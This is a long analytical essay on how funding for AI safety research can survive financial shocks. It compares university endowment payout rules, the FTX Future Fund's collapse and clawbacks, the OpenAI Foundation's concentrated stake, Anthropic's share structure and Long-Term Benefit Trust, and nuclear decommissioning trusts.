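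According to NBER's summary, universities with more of these investments made larger cuts to faculty and secretaries after a loss of a given size. That analysis appears in the early draft but not in the 2012 revision, so it deserves less weight than the main results. But the mechanism is simple enough that a safety funder would be unwise to ignore it.

Universities can invest patiently through a crash while being quick to cut jobs. Institutional Investor's *Are Endowments Contrarians?* describes research on 12 leading American endowments between 1900 and 2017. In the three years after a crisis began, the endowments typically bought more shares, while prices were low. This is good investing, but money used to buy shares is not available to fund laboratories.

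Brown (2024), in *Discussion of Avery, Ehrenberg, Hill, and Weber*, notes that trustees could fund a professorship more safely by holding mostly bonds whose income matches the salary, as an insurance company does for the pensions it has promised. Few universities do this, because shares and private equity have higher expected returns. Anyone endowing a safety team faces the same choice. Holding five years of salaries in bonds would give up some growth, but the team could keep working through most crashes without anyone having to sell investments at a loss. This protection would matter even more for an endowment otherwise held in one company's shares.

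### The legal minimum for foundations

American universities have no legal minimum payout, unlike private foundations that mainly give grants. Rosen and Sappington trace the foundations' requirement to a 1969 law that made them pay out at least 6% of their assets each year. Congress lowered the minimum to 5% of net investment assets in 1981. Universities and "operating" foundations, which run their own programmes, are exempt on the ground that they have workforces to pay and might need the money later.

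A 5% minimum payout would have changed what universities spent, since a quarter of the yearly payouts in the data Brown and colleagues used were 4.5% of the endowment's value or less. Milton and Ehrenberg (2014) simulated a minimum spending rule in *University endowment growth* and found that it raised average payouts for endowments of every size in nearly all years. University leaders object that a minimum would interfere with their independence and that donors have restricted much of the money.

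A foundation's legal minimum payout is a percentage of its assets, so it offers little protection in a crash. If a foundation's investments fall from $1 billion to $700 million, it can cut its grants from $50 million to $35 million and still obey the law. That 30% cut would come in the year when the people it funds are least likely to find money elsewhere. The legal minimum prevents hoarding, but slowing the fall in spending takes an averaging rule, which bases payouts on several years of asset values. A foundation that wanted to protect safety research could promise to pay the averaged amount or the legal minimum, whichever is higher. This would use up its capital faster in a long slump, so trustees who want the foundation to last forever would resist it.

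### Endowments and the federal research cuts

In 2025 American universities faced a political shock rather than a market crash. The White House's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health by nearly $18 billion and the National Science Foundation by $5.1 billion, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Higher Education's Uncertain Fiscal Future* (2025). The administration also terminated or froze existing grants at several universities. Endowments, meanwhile, returned an average of 10.9% in the year to June 2025.

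Universities withdrew $33.4 billion from their endowments that year, 11% more than the year before, according to Institutional Investor's report on the sector's annual survey. The Financial Times, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are universities running down their endowments?* (2026), called the increase the sharpest since 2010. Endowments covered an average of 15.2% of operating costs, up from 10.9% in 2023.

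Those figures look like the insurance Black and Merton had in mind, but rising markets would have raised payouts under the usual rules even without federal cuts. *Higher Endowment Spending Needed for Some in Challenging Environment*, a survey by the investment consultancy Cambridge Associates, better separates the effect of the cuts from that of the markets. It found that 80% of institutions kept to their spending policy in 2025, 15% spent more and 5% spent less. Those planning to exceed their policy in 2026 mostly blamed federal cuts and strained budgets. So a minority used their endowments as insurance, but at a time when their investments were rising.

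Columbia University's trustees authorized a temporary extra payout of 0.5% for fiscal 2026 on top of the standard 4.5%, according to Insight Into Academia's *Columbia Taps Endowment to Stabilize Research Funding*. The extra payout is about $80 million from a $15.9 billion endowment. Columbia also set up two funds, financed partly by the endowment, that gave researchers more than 500 bridge grants of up to $100,000 each. Claire Shipman, the acting president, said the grants were "not intended to replace federal support" but would let researchers finish projects or look for other funders. Keeping research staff together in this way is a sensible use of a reserve.

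Donor restrictions limited what Columbia could do, since they cover about two-thirds of its 6,700 funds. Smaller colleges have the same problem. Hiram College in Ohio had 325 restricted funds, and a college that wants to spend such money on something else generally needs approval from the state attorney general, according to Fortune (2026). These restrictions are useful to a donor who wants to protect safety research, because they bind the university's managers more tightly than any payout rule. But they do not prevent substitution, as Avery and colleagues note.

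Even all universities' endowments together could not have replaced federal research funding. The federal government provided nearly $60 billion for university research in 2023, while universities spent about $35 billion from endowments on everything, including student aid, according to Higher Education Today's *No, Endowments Are Not the Answer to Federal Attacks on Higher Ed*. The article comes from the American Council on Education, which lobbies for universities, but the comparison is fair.

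A long dispute can quickly make even a rich institution less willing to spend, as happened at Harvard. The university ran a $113 million operating deficit in the year to June 2025. According to the student newspaper Harvard Independent, it spent hundreds of millions of dollars sustaining research after the government cut off its grants. A court ruled the freeze unconstitutional in September 2025, but Harvard still became more cautious about drawing on its endowment.

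One reason was that the government could also take money from the endowment. The July 2025 law that cut the CFPB's funding cap also raised the federal tax on the wealthiest universities' endowment income from 1.4% to 8%. Harvard officials estimated that the tax, the lost grants and related pressures could together cost the university up to $1 billion a year.

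## Funders whose wealth sits in one company: the FTX Future Fund and the OpenAI Foundation

Some funders of AI safety research have depended on a single company for their wealth. A university endowment usually spreads its money across many investments, so a crash takes only part of it. The FTX Future Fund collapsed within days in November 2022 and left researchers without money it had promised them. The OpenAI Foundation has promised far more, and its wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI.

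### The Future Fund's short life

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022 his foundation opened the Future Fund to pay for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on safe AI and on preventing pandemics. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Most of the money was to come from Bankman-Fried, with large contributions from three colleagues.

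The fund gave quickly, letting more than 100 outsiders recommend grants from budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and usually reviewing their choices within 72 hours. By June 2022 it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). AI projects received 76 of these but only about $20 million, or 15% of the money. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* lists $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, and $1.5 million for Cornell University. By 1 September the fund had awarded a total of $160 million.

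That November a news report described the close ties between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which FTX no longer had. On 10 November the Future Fund's staff resigned, writing that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

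Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. His only funding for fees and living costs was a $158,000 grant from the fund, which had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until 31 January to find another funder, and he left on 1 February. The investigative news organization ProPublica was better placed. It had received the first instalment of a $5 million grant for reporting on pandemics from a Bankman-Fried family foundation, which then put the remaining two instalments on hold. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that ProPublica's leaders promised staff they would continue the work with other money.

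### Why nobody had set capital aside

The Future Fund had no endowment. Shortly before FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried told the New York Times that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he was not liquid enough to endow it. Much of his fortune was in FTX shares and digital tokens linked to FTX, which he could not easily turn into cash, so his companies found the money as gifts came due. Fortune (2023) reported on a lawsuit by the bankruptcy estate alleging that Alameda sold about $4 million of Bitcoin to pay for a single gift to Stanford for pandemic preparedness.

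*Why didn't the FTX Foundation secure its bag*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that leaving the foundation's money tied to FTX was poor risk management even without the fraud. It argues that Bankman-Fried should have given shares or cryptocurrency to a foundation that FTX insiders did not control, and that the foundation should have sold them. A professional investor replied that selling shares in a private company to other investors would have been "extremely easy" in 2020 and 2021. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that Bankman-Fried himself cashed out $300 million during FTX's fundraising.

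Another commenter thought the real failure was the fraud and that an endowment would not have helped. Once a foundation's directors suspect that its money came from fraud, they have to stop paying it out, and a court would probably freeze it. An endowment does help when an honest company fails, because a foundation that sold its shares two years earlier still has the cash. If the company was stealing from its customers, whether the foundation can keep the money depends on when the gift was made and where the money came from.

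### Taking grants back

When a company goes bankrupt, the people managing its estate try to recover money for its creditors, sometimes including money that went to charity. Recovering past payments this way is called a clawback. Howcroft explained that payments made in the 90 days before an American bankruptcy filing can be clawed back. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the estate can also recover older gifts if the company was insolvent when it made them, because the company received nothing of equal value in return. Federal law lets the estate reach back two years for these gifts and some state laws up to six, with limited exceptions for charitable gifts.

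Such a claim depends mainly on the donor's financial condition at the time of the gift, so an independent board gives a charity only limited protection. An external trust generally puts money beyond the reach of the spender's creditors, but it has to receive the money while the donor can afford to give it.

In February 2023 FTX's new managers asked everyone who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month. The University of Toronto prepared to return a research grant of nearly $500,000 (The Logic, *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant*), and Stanford agreed to return over $5.5 million (Blockworks, *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*). That October FTX's bankruptcy estate sought information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit (PYMNTS, *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment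 to AI Nonprofit*).

The largest repayment announced by a recipient in this field came from Effective Ventures, which then housed several charities in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money. It paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. Some of that money may have come from donors unconnected to FTX, since the announcement mentions money "allocated to pay the settlement" with the original donor's support.

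A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that FTX's companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing any of them, and its lawyers had decided that the smallest gifts would cost more to pursue than they were worth. Molly noted in *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, that many people with grants below $50,000 had still received demand letters. The deadline for suing American grantees passed in November 2024, except for those who had agreed to extend it, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. So for two years, researchers who had already received grants could not be sure of keeping them.

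### How another funder responded

The obvious replacement was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had no money in FTX, but Meta's share price had fallen that year and Open Philanthropy's available capital had shrunk. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy announced that it was pausing most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and related work. It kept its existing promises and said it would cover funding gaps that would badly disrupt its main grantees.

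Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people the Future Fund had left unpaid. It promised to take the value of stability into account but judged the applications by its usual standards, and it did not plan to insure anyone against clawbacks (Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*). It later recorded $753,162 in grants to help individuals move on to other work, and separately supported some of the affected organizations.

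The pause lasted less than two months. To set a new standard, staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, along with some from the Future Fund, and worked out how much they could spend each year if the capital had to last 20 to 50 years. They estimated that about 55% of Open Philanthropy's own recent grants in these areas, by value, would have met the higher standard. Open Philanthropy still expected total funding for this work to stay flat or rise, because it now had many more good projects to choose from. A project that would have won a grant in 2021 could therefore be turned down in 2023 even if the budget had not been cut.

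Open Philanthropy's assets fell by half and then recovered half of the loss, according to a later account of its progress. Yet it recommended over $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022, up from about $400 million the year before. It did cut its planned giving to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million, which was still more than in 2021. A funder with a large reserve and a plan to spend it over decades can keep grants growing through a deep fall in its assets. Open Philanthropy also had money already in foundations, and Meta shares made up less of its donors' portfolio than outsiders assumed.

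The two shocks were not independent, though. Cryptocurrency prices and technology shares both fell in 2022, so one big funder of AI safety disappeared in the same year that the other became poorer.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and promises

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a for-profit company underneath it. In October 2025 OpenAI finished a restructuring that left the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the company. OpenAI valued that stake at $130 billion at the time. The Foundation's board stayed in charge of the company, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026).

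The Foundation then committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for helping society withstand the dangers of AI, but set no time frame. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, including the first money towards the $25 billion (Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). That would be a steep increase from the $7.6 million it gave out in 2024. But at $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take more than 25 years to spend, because the annual figure also covers jobs and community programmes.

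The part meant for AI safety is much smaller and has no fixed share. Some months later, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. He divides the programme into biological threats, cybersecurity, AI's effect on young people, and the safety of AI models, which includes independent testing and alignment research. An equal split among the four areas would give model safety about $33 million, which is more than the Future Fund had spent on AI by June 2022 but only about 3% of the $1 billion plan.

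Zaremba argues that OpenAI's founders once saw alignment as the main problem, and that it is now only part of a larger one. That may be right, but it also means that the Foundation could keep its $25 billion promise while spending nearly all of the money on medicine. Similarly, OpenAI could answer questions about its computing pledge by counting every kind of safety work.

Taylor's announcement sets no timetable for selling shares and no minimum for yearly spending, which leaves those decisions to the Foundation's board. While OpenAI remains private, the Foundation would have to find investors to buy its shares, usually on terms the company accepts. A stock market listing would make selling easier, although large shareholders commonly have to wait several months after a listing to sell.

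Private grant-giving foundations must by law pay out at least 5% a year, which would be $6.5 billion on a $130 billion stake. The planned $1 billion is under 0.8% of the stake, which suggests that the Foundation does not expect the rule to apply to it. Taylor also chairs the company's board, so the same people would decide how fast to sell the shares and how to protect their price.

### When the company is in trouble

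If a scandal or a failed product halved OpenAI's value, the company would look for savings. It has already reorganized its safety teams several times, even while revenue was growing. The Foundation would lose half its wealth at the same time, putting outside researchers' grants at risk just when the company most needed independent scrutiny.

If OpenAI dropped a piece of safety research and the Foundation then paid a university to do it, total safety spending would not grow, even though the Foundation's grants had. The published commitments do not rule out this substitution. A maintenance-of-effort rule, which would require OpenAI to keep up its own research spending, would depend on figures that the company does not publish.

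On paper, however, the stake is large enough to cover the promises even if its value fell very steeply. The table starts from the stake's value in October 2025 and ignores any money already spent.

| Fall in value | Stake, $ billion | $1 billion a year as a share of the stake | $25 billion as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 0.8% | 19% |
| 25% | 97.5 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 50% | 65 | 1.5% | 38% |
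| 80% | 26 | 3.8% | 96% |

The Foundation's weak point is raising cash. If OpenAI's share price fell by 50%, the Foundation would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same $1 billion, and buyers might be scarce or demand a discount. Its directors might reasonably prefer to wait for the price to recover. After losses, university trustees often paid out less than their own rules required, and the Foundation has not announced a payout rule.

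The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is the first real test of these promises. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. OpenAI is private and its shares have no daily price, so a fall in the value of the foundation's stake may show only when the company next sells shares. If the stake had also fallen by a quarter, $1 billion would still be about 1% of it.

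The Foundation's commitments do not depend on a share price, so the slump does not automatically reduce either one. A delay would be hard to spot, because the $25 billion has no deadline and the Foundation has until March 2027 to spend the first $1 billion. The grants that directors approve this winter will be better evidence of any delay than their statements about long-term plans.

Anthropic's founders and staff may become another large source of money for AI safety, but much of their wealth also sits in one company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Some of these pledges are only intentions. Donors who have already given shares to a charity can't take them back, but the shares can still lose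 value until the charity sells them. A slump across the AI industry would hit these donors and the OpenAI Foundation together, as the 2022 slump hit the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy.

### What protection would cost

Selling some shares early is the simplest remedy. At the October 2025 valuation, the Foundation could have put aside five years of grants at $1 billion a year by selling less than 4% of its stake and buying government bonds. If OpenAI's value then doubled, the Foundation would have given up about $5 billion of growth, less the interest on the bonds, which is small beside its remaining stake of about $250 billion.

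Selling has other drawbacks. Buyers may see a sale by the owner who knows the company best as a sign of trouble, which could lower the share price for everyone, including employees. Much larger sales would also shrink the Foundation's stake, although its control does not depend only on the size of that stake. Donors who believe that AI companies will keep growing have a serious argument for waiting, since each share sold later might pay for several times as much research. But that argument depends on research in ten years being as useful as research now, and many AI safety funders think the next few years matter most.

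Spreading the proceeds over other investments helps less if many of them are technology shares. A Nasdaq index fund would have fallen along with the AI companies in autumn 2026. A funder can avoid this problem by holding bonds for the money it expects to spend within a few years.

Paying grants in advance extends the protection to researchers. A laboratory that receives four years of salaries at the start can keep working even if its funder runs out of money in the second year. However, the funder can no longer stop paying for a project that fails, and the laboratory has to manage money it won't need for years. The payment also has to come well before any bankruptcy. If the Future Fund had paid Kettnaker his whole $158,000 in October 2022, he would have had enough for nearly three years of fees and living costs, but the estate could have asked for the money back because the payment would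 have fallen within the 90 days before the bankruptcy.

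## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its share structure

Selling shares early protects money that a donor has already decided to spend on safety. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has instead concentrated on who controls the company. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on most questions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, kept the right to choose most of the directors. These rights set no money aside, so they protect safety spending only while the people who hold them want it to continue.

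### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

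This form mainly gives directors freedom. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the board may pursue profit and the mission at the same time. A shareholder would therefore struggle to win a lawsuit against directors who paid for research with no obvious commercial return. But the law sets no minimum commitment to the mission. Directors who halved safety research in a bad year could say that they had weighed all the interests and put the company's survival first, and Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over that balance. Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form permits directors to consider the public interest without making them directly accountable for it, and it created the trust to address this.

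### Who votes on what

Anthropic now has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
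| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven together own roughly 10% of the company and have pledged to give most of that stake away. With ordinary shares, they would have little say once public investors arrived, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The single Class F share keeps them at 50.1% of the votes however many shares they give away or the company issues. If most of the co-founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have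 remained in the holding company for 90 days.

The trust's single Class T share has no expiry date. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic describes them as advisers on critical decisions about AI's risks, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Their only power over a budget is to choose directors who will approve or reject it.

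The trust is also entitled to advance notice of some actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the rules in force before the listing: handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Neither concerns spending. The post also reports that in early October the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since May. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

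The listing changed who could overrule the trust. In October the company's charter gave other shareholders no way to do so, but loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement let a large majority of them dissolve the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter writer's close reading of the prospectus, reports that under the new structure the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders already control general votes through Class F, but they also need the employees' Class E votes to override the trust.

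Employees might refuse to help founders abandon safety work, since many joined because of it. But they also own shares, so a slump would make them poorer. The staff revolt that helped bring Altman back to OpenAI shows that employees do not always side with the overseers.

The change reduced outside investors' influence. Holders of preferred shares used to elect one director, but the trust and the founders together can now elect the whole board. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the structure did not change again between the October filing and the 2 November amendment.

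### No promised amount for safety

The opening of the prospectus describes this structure as consistent with Anthropic's commitment to AI safety, but it sets no minimum budget, share of revenue or share of computing power for safety research. None of the ten main points Mowshowitz drew from the filing is a spending commitment either. On this evidence, Anthropic has not committed to any level of safety spending.

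In October the company set up the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund for other public purposes, with 5% of its shares. These 846.8 million shares were worth about $82 billion at the price on the first day of trading. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might give to non-profits or directly to groups of people, for example to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic says it keeps safety research inside the company because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit.

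That argument is reasonable for research that makes the next model more reliable, because customers will pay for reliability. It is much weaker for work on dangers that no current product poses, which is the work most vulnerable to cuts when money is short.

The fund would also be a poor reserve for safety research, even if the board changed its purpose. It is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so in a bankruptcy its assets would probably go to Anthropic's creditors. Those assets are Anthropic's own shares, which would lose their value in the same crisis.

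Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow the development of its most advanced models only if the whole industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its AI research. A company that sees its position this way will find it hard to move researchers and chips to work that rivals are neglecting.

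Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote itself, ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. The amendment of 2 November added a warning that the company "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, which Rijo explains would trigger extra safety rules. The policy could therefore soon force some safety spending to rise, but it doesn't guarantee that spending because Anthropic can rewrite it.

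### Cash in hand and computing contracts

Anthropic has large financial reserves. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its IPO raised another $81.3 billion, more than any before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders who sold shares.

The company's commitments to suppliers are much larger. An amendment of 10 November listed purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic does not use the capacity.

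Anthropic's income is far less certain. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of them can cut back or leave at short notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services.

To see how this mismatch affects optional spending, suppose a company earns and spends 100, of which 70 goes on fixed computing contracts and 5 on safety research, and its income then falls by 20%.

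| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 80 |
| Fixed computing contracts | 70 | 70 |
| Safety research | 5 | 1.7 |
| Everything else | 25 | 8.3 |

The computing contracts are fixed, so the whole loss of 20 comes out of the other 30. If managers spread it evenly, safety research loses 67% of its budget, 3.3 times the 20% cut to the total budget, even though nobody singled out safety. If the company could cancel half of its computing contracts, the loss would be spread over 65 instead of 30, and each flexible line would lose only 31%.

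Anthropic can use its cash to delay such cuts. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter 2026 level of $17.0 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, it would total about $288 billion. With its cash and all the proceeds of the share sale, the company would have roughly $500 billion. After the $451.6 billion of commitments, about $49 billion would remain, or $11.5 billion a year, for salaries and everything else. Costs other than computing ran at about $10 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so the company could just about sustain its current spending. A lasting 20% fall in revenue would remove $58 billion and leave nothing for staff.

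This is a harsh scenario. Revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, and Anthropic could raise more money, renegotiate contracts or let other companies use spare capacity. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. But Anthropic may also sign more contracts, and the prospectus warns that it has to expand revenue rapidly to meet its existing ones.

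Fixed contracts for chips could help safety researchers if customers leave, because Anthropic would have to pay for the chips anyway and could lend them to safety teams at little extra cost. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power. But managers might equally use the chips to train a better product and win the customers back, or rent them out. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, but that total does not show how much went to safety.

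### Shareholders, founders and trustees

The structure protects best against impatient shareholders. According to the prospectus, public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. If fund managers demanded that Anthropic drop unprofitable research, the founders could ignore them. A hostile buyer also could not take control and impose cost targets like those BP set after it bought the Texas City refinery. Popular AI accepts that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns.

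Founders with a majority of the votes still have reasons to care about quarterly results, because shareholders can sell, and a low share price makes new money more expensive to raise and reduces the value of employees' shares. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's duty to its mission. Investors showed little sign of this on the first day of trading, when the shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

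The structure does not protect safety spending if the founders themselves decide to cut it. They might do so reluctantly, to pay for computing contracts, or because they had come to believe that a commercial lead mattered more for safety than research did. Popular AI also concludes that the arrangement concentrates authority in a small group. It protects that group's judgment, which favours safety work today but could change without any shareholder asking for a change.

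OpenAI's history supports this more sceptical reading. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI while it closed or reorganized its safety teams, and that control did not preserve the teams or their computing power. Anthropic's trustees could do more if they chose directors who insisted on a minimum safety budget, because those directors would hold most of the votes on the board, but nothing requires the trustees to do so.

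Even well-chosen directors would need to know that a cut was happening. If Anthropic had to notify the trust before cutting safety staff or computing by more than a set amount, the trustees could question the decision or replace directors while the teams still existed. This would cost the company almost nothing, but it would not reserve any money for safety, and people could still decide to make the cut.

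Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once the founders have left and the Class F share is gone. He considers it a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but at the time of the filing one of the five seats was empty and the others were held by a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

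## Money held outside the company: nuclear decommissioning trusts and coal mine bonds

Anthropic's trustees can choose directors, but they hold no money for safety research. Owners of American nuclear plants must place money for decommissioning with an outside trustee, who continues to hold it even if the owner goes bankrupt. Decommissioning is a distant safety task that involves dismantling a closed reactor and removing enough radioactive material for the regulator to end the plant's licence. Owners have to pay for it just as the plant stops earning money. Coal companies face a similar cost because American law makes them restore the land they mine. Until 2016, several states accepted little more than a promise to pay from some of the largest companies.

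### How reactor owners build up the money

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, introduced its decommissioning funding rule in 1988. The current version, NRC's *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, requires every owner to show how it will pay. Owners must keep any money they set aside in an account, usually a trust, that is separate from their other assets and outside their control. The institution managing the account must be regulated by a state or federal agency.

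The owner of a nuclear plant can deposit the full cost of decommissioning before the plant starts operating or when it buys the plant, or it can make regular deposits over the plant's life. Only owners with a reliable way to charge customers for decommissioning, such as a regulated electricity price, may rely on regular deposits alone. Other owners must pay up front or cover the shortfall another way, such as with a guarantee from their parent company.

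A formula sets the minimum. For a pressurized-water reactor, the most common American type, it is:

Minimum in 1986 prices = $75 million + ($8,800 × the reactor's heat output in megawatts)

The amount stops rising at $105 million, for reactors of 3,400 megawatts or more. Boiling-water reactors, the other common type, need up to $135 million. Each year the owner multiplies this figure by an adjustment for rising costs:

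Adjustment = 0.65 × labour + 0.13 × energy + 0.22 × waste burial

Each term is the current cost divided by the 1986 cost. Suppose labour and energy cost 2.5 times as much as in 1986 and burying waste costs eight times as much. The adjustment is then 3.71, and a 3,000-megawatt pressurized-water reactor needs $101.4 million × 3.71, or about $376 million. In 2022 the NRC put the usual cost of decommissioning a reactor at $300 million to $400 million.

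The owner does not need all of that at once, because it may assume that the fund will grow 2% a year faster than inflation until the plant closes. To meet a $376 million target, it needs $253 million with 20 years left, or $170 million with 40 years left. The growth rate is cautious, but the calculation depends on the plant staying open that long.

Entergy, the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant, had supplemented the plant's decommissioning fund with a $40 million parent company guarantee. After the NRC extended the plant's licence by 20 years, to March 2032, Entergy said in April 2011 that it would cancel the guarantee because the fund now had longer to grow. The NRC required Entergy to keep the guarantee while lawsuits over the plant continued, according to VermontBiz's *NRC says Entergy must still guarantee Vermont Yankee decommissioning pending lawsuits*. Entergy closed the plant in December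 2014, more than 17 years before the licence was due to expire.

Owners report on their funds at least every two years, or every year if a plant is within five years of closing. The NRC can change an owner's schedule of deposits if the fund is growing too slowly.

The NRC used to know much less about decommissioning funds. At a briefing in late 1995, its staff told the commissioners that some utilities had taken money out of their funds during the year and put it back later. William Russell, who ran the agency's reactor office, was less worried about safety at working plants, because the NRC could order an owner that was short of money to shut down. The NRC can't use that threat once a plant has closed, so the money has to be set aside beforehand.

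NRC (2002) tightened the terms of the trusts, especially for owners without regulated prices. These owners may not pick the trust's investments. Before decommissioning starts, their trustees must give the NRC 30 working days' notice of any payment other than running costs, and cannot make it if the agency objects. The trustees also may not buy the owner's securities, which keeps the fund from collapsing along with the company. Anthropic's public benefit fund, by contrast, consists of Anthropic shares.

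### The crash of 2008

An outside trustee can protect a fund from the owner but not from a falling stock market. *2009 Summary of Decommissioning Funding Status Reports for Nuclear Power Reactors* (Leeds, 2009) reported that 27 of the country's 104 operating reactors had decommissioning funding shortfalls at the end of 2008, totaling more than $2.4 billion. Over two years, the funds had shrunk from $35.8 billion to $31.3 billion, and from 84% to 67% of the required minimum.

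| Type of owner | Reactors | Reactors short | Average fall in fund, 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to charge customers for decommissioning | 67 | 9 | 11% |
| Without that power | 28 | 16 | 18% |
| Mixed ownership | 9 | 2 | 15% |

Decommissioning funds fell short at over half of the reactors whose owners cannot charge customers for the cost, against 13% of those whose owners can. Owners who can charge customers can rebuild a fund through electricity bills, while the others mostly have to wait for their investments to recover or find the money themselves.

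Because a typical nuclear decommissioning trust held 60% shares and 40% bonds, the funds lost about 20% in 2008, while the S&P 500 share index lost almost 39%. But owners' yearly deposits had also dropped, from an average of $1.5 billion before 2003 to about $562 million in 2008. Some of this drop was reasonable, because buyers of plants had paid in advance and longer licences spread the deposits over more years. Owners also reduced deposits when share prices were rising, which left the trusts with less money to absorb the crash. A 36% fall in shares between 2000 and 2002 had caused far less trouble.

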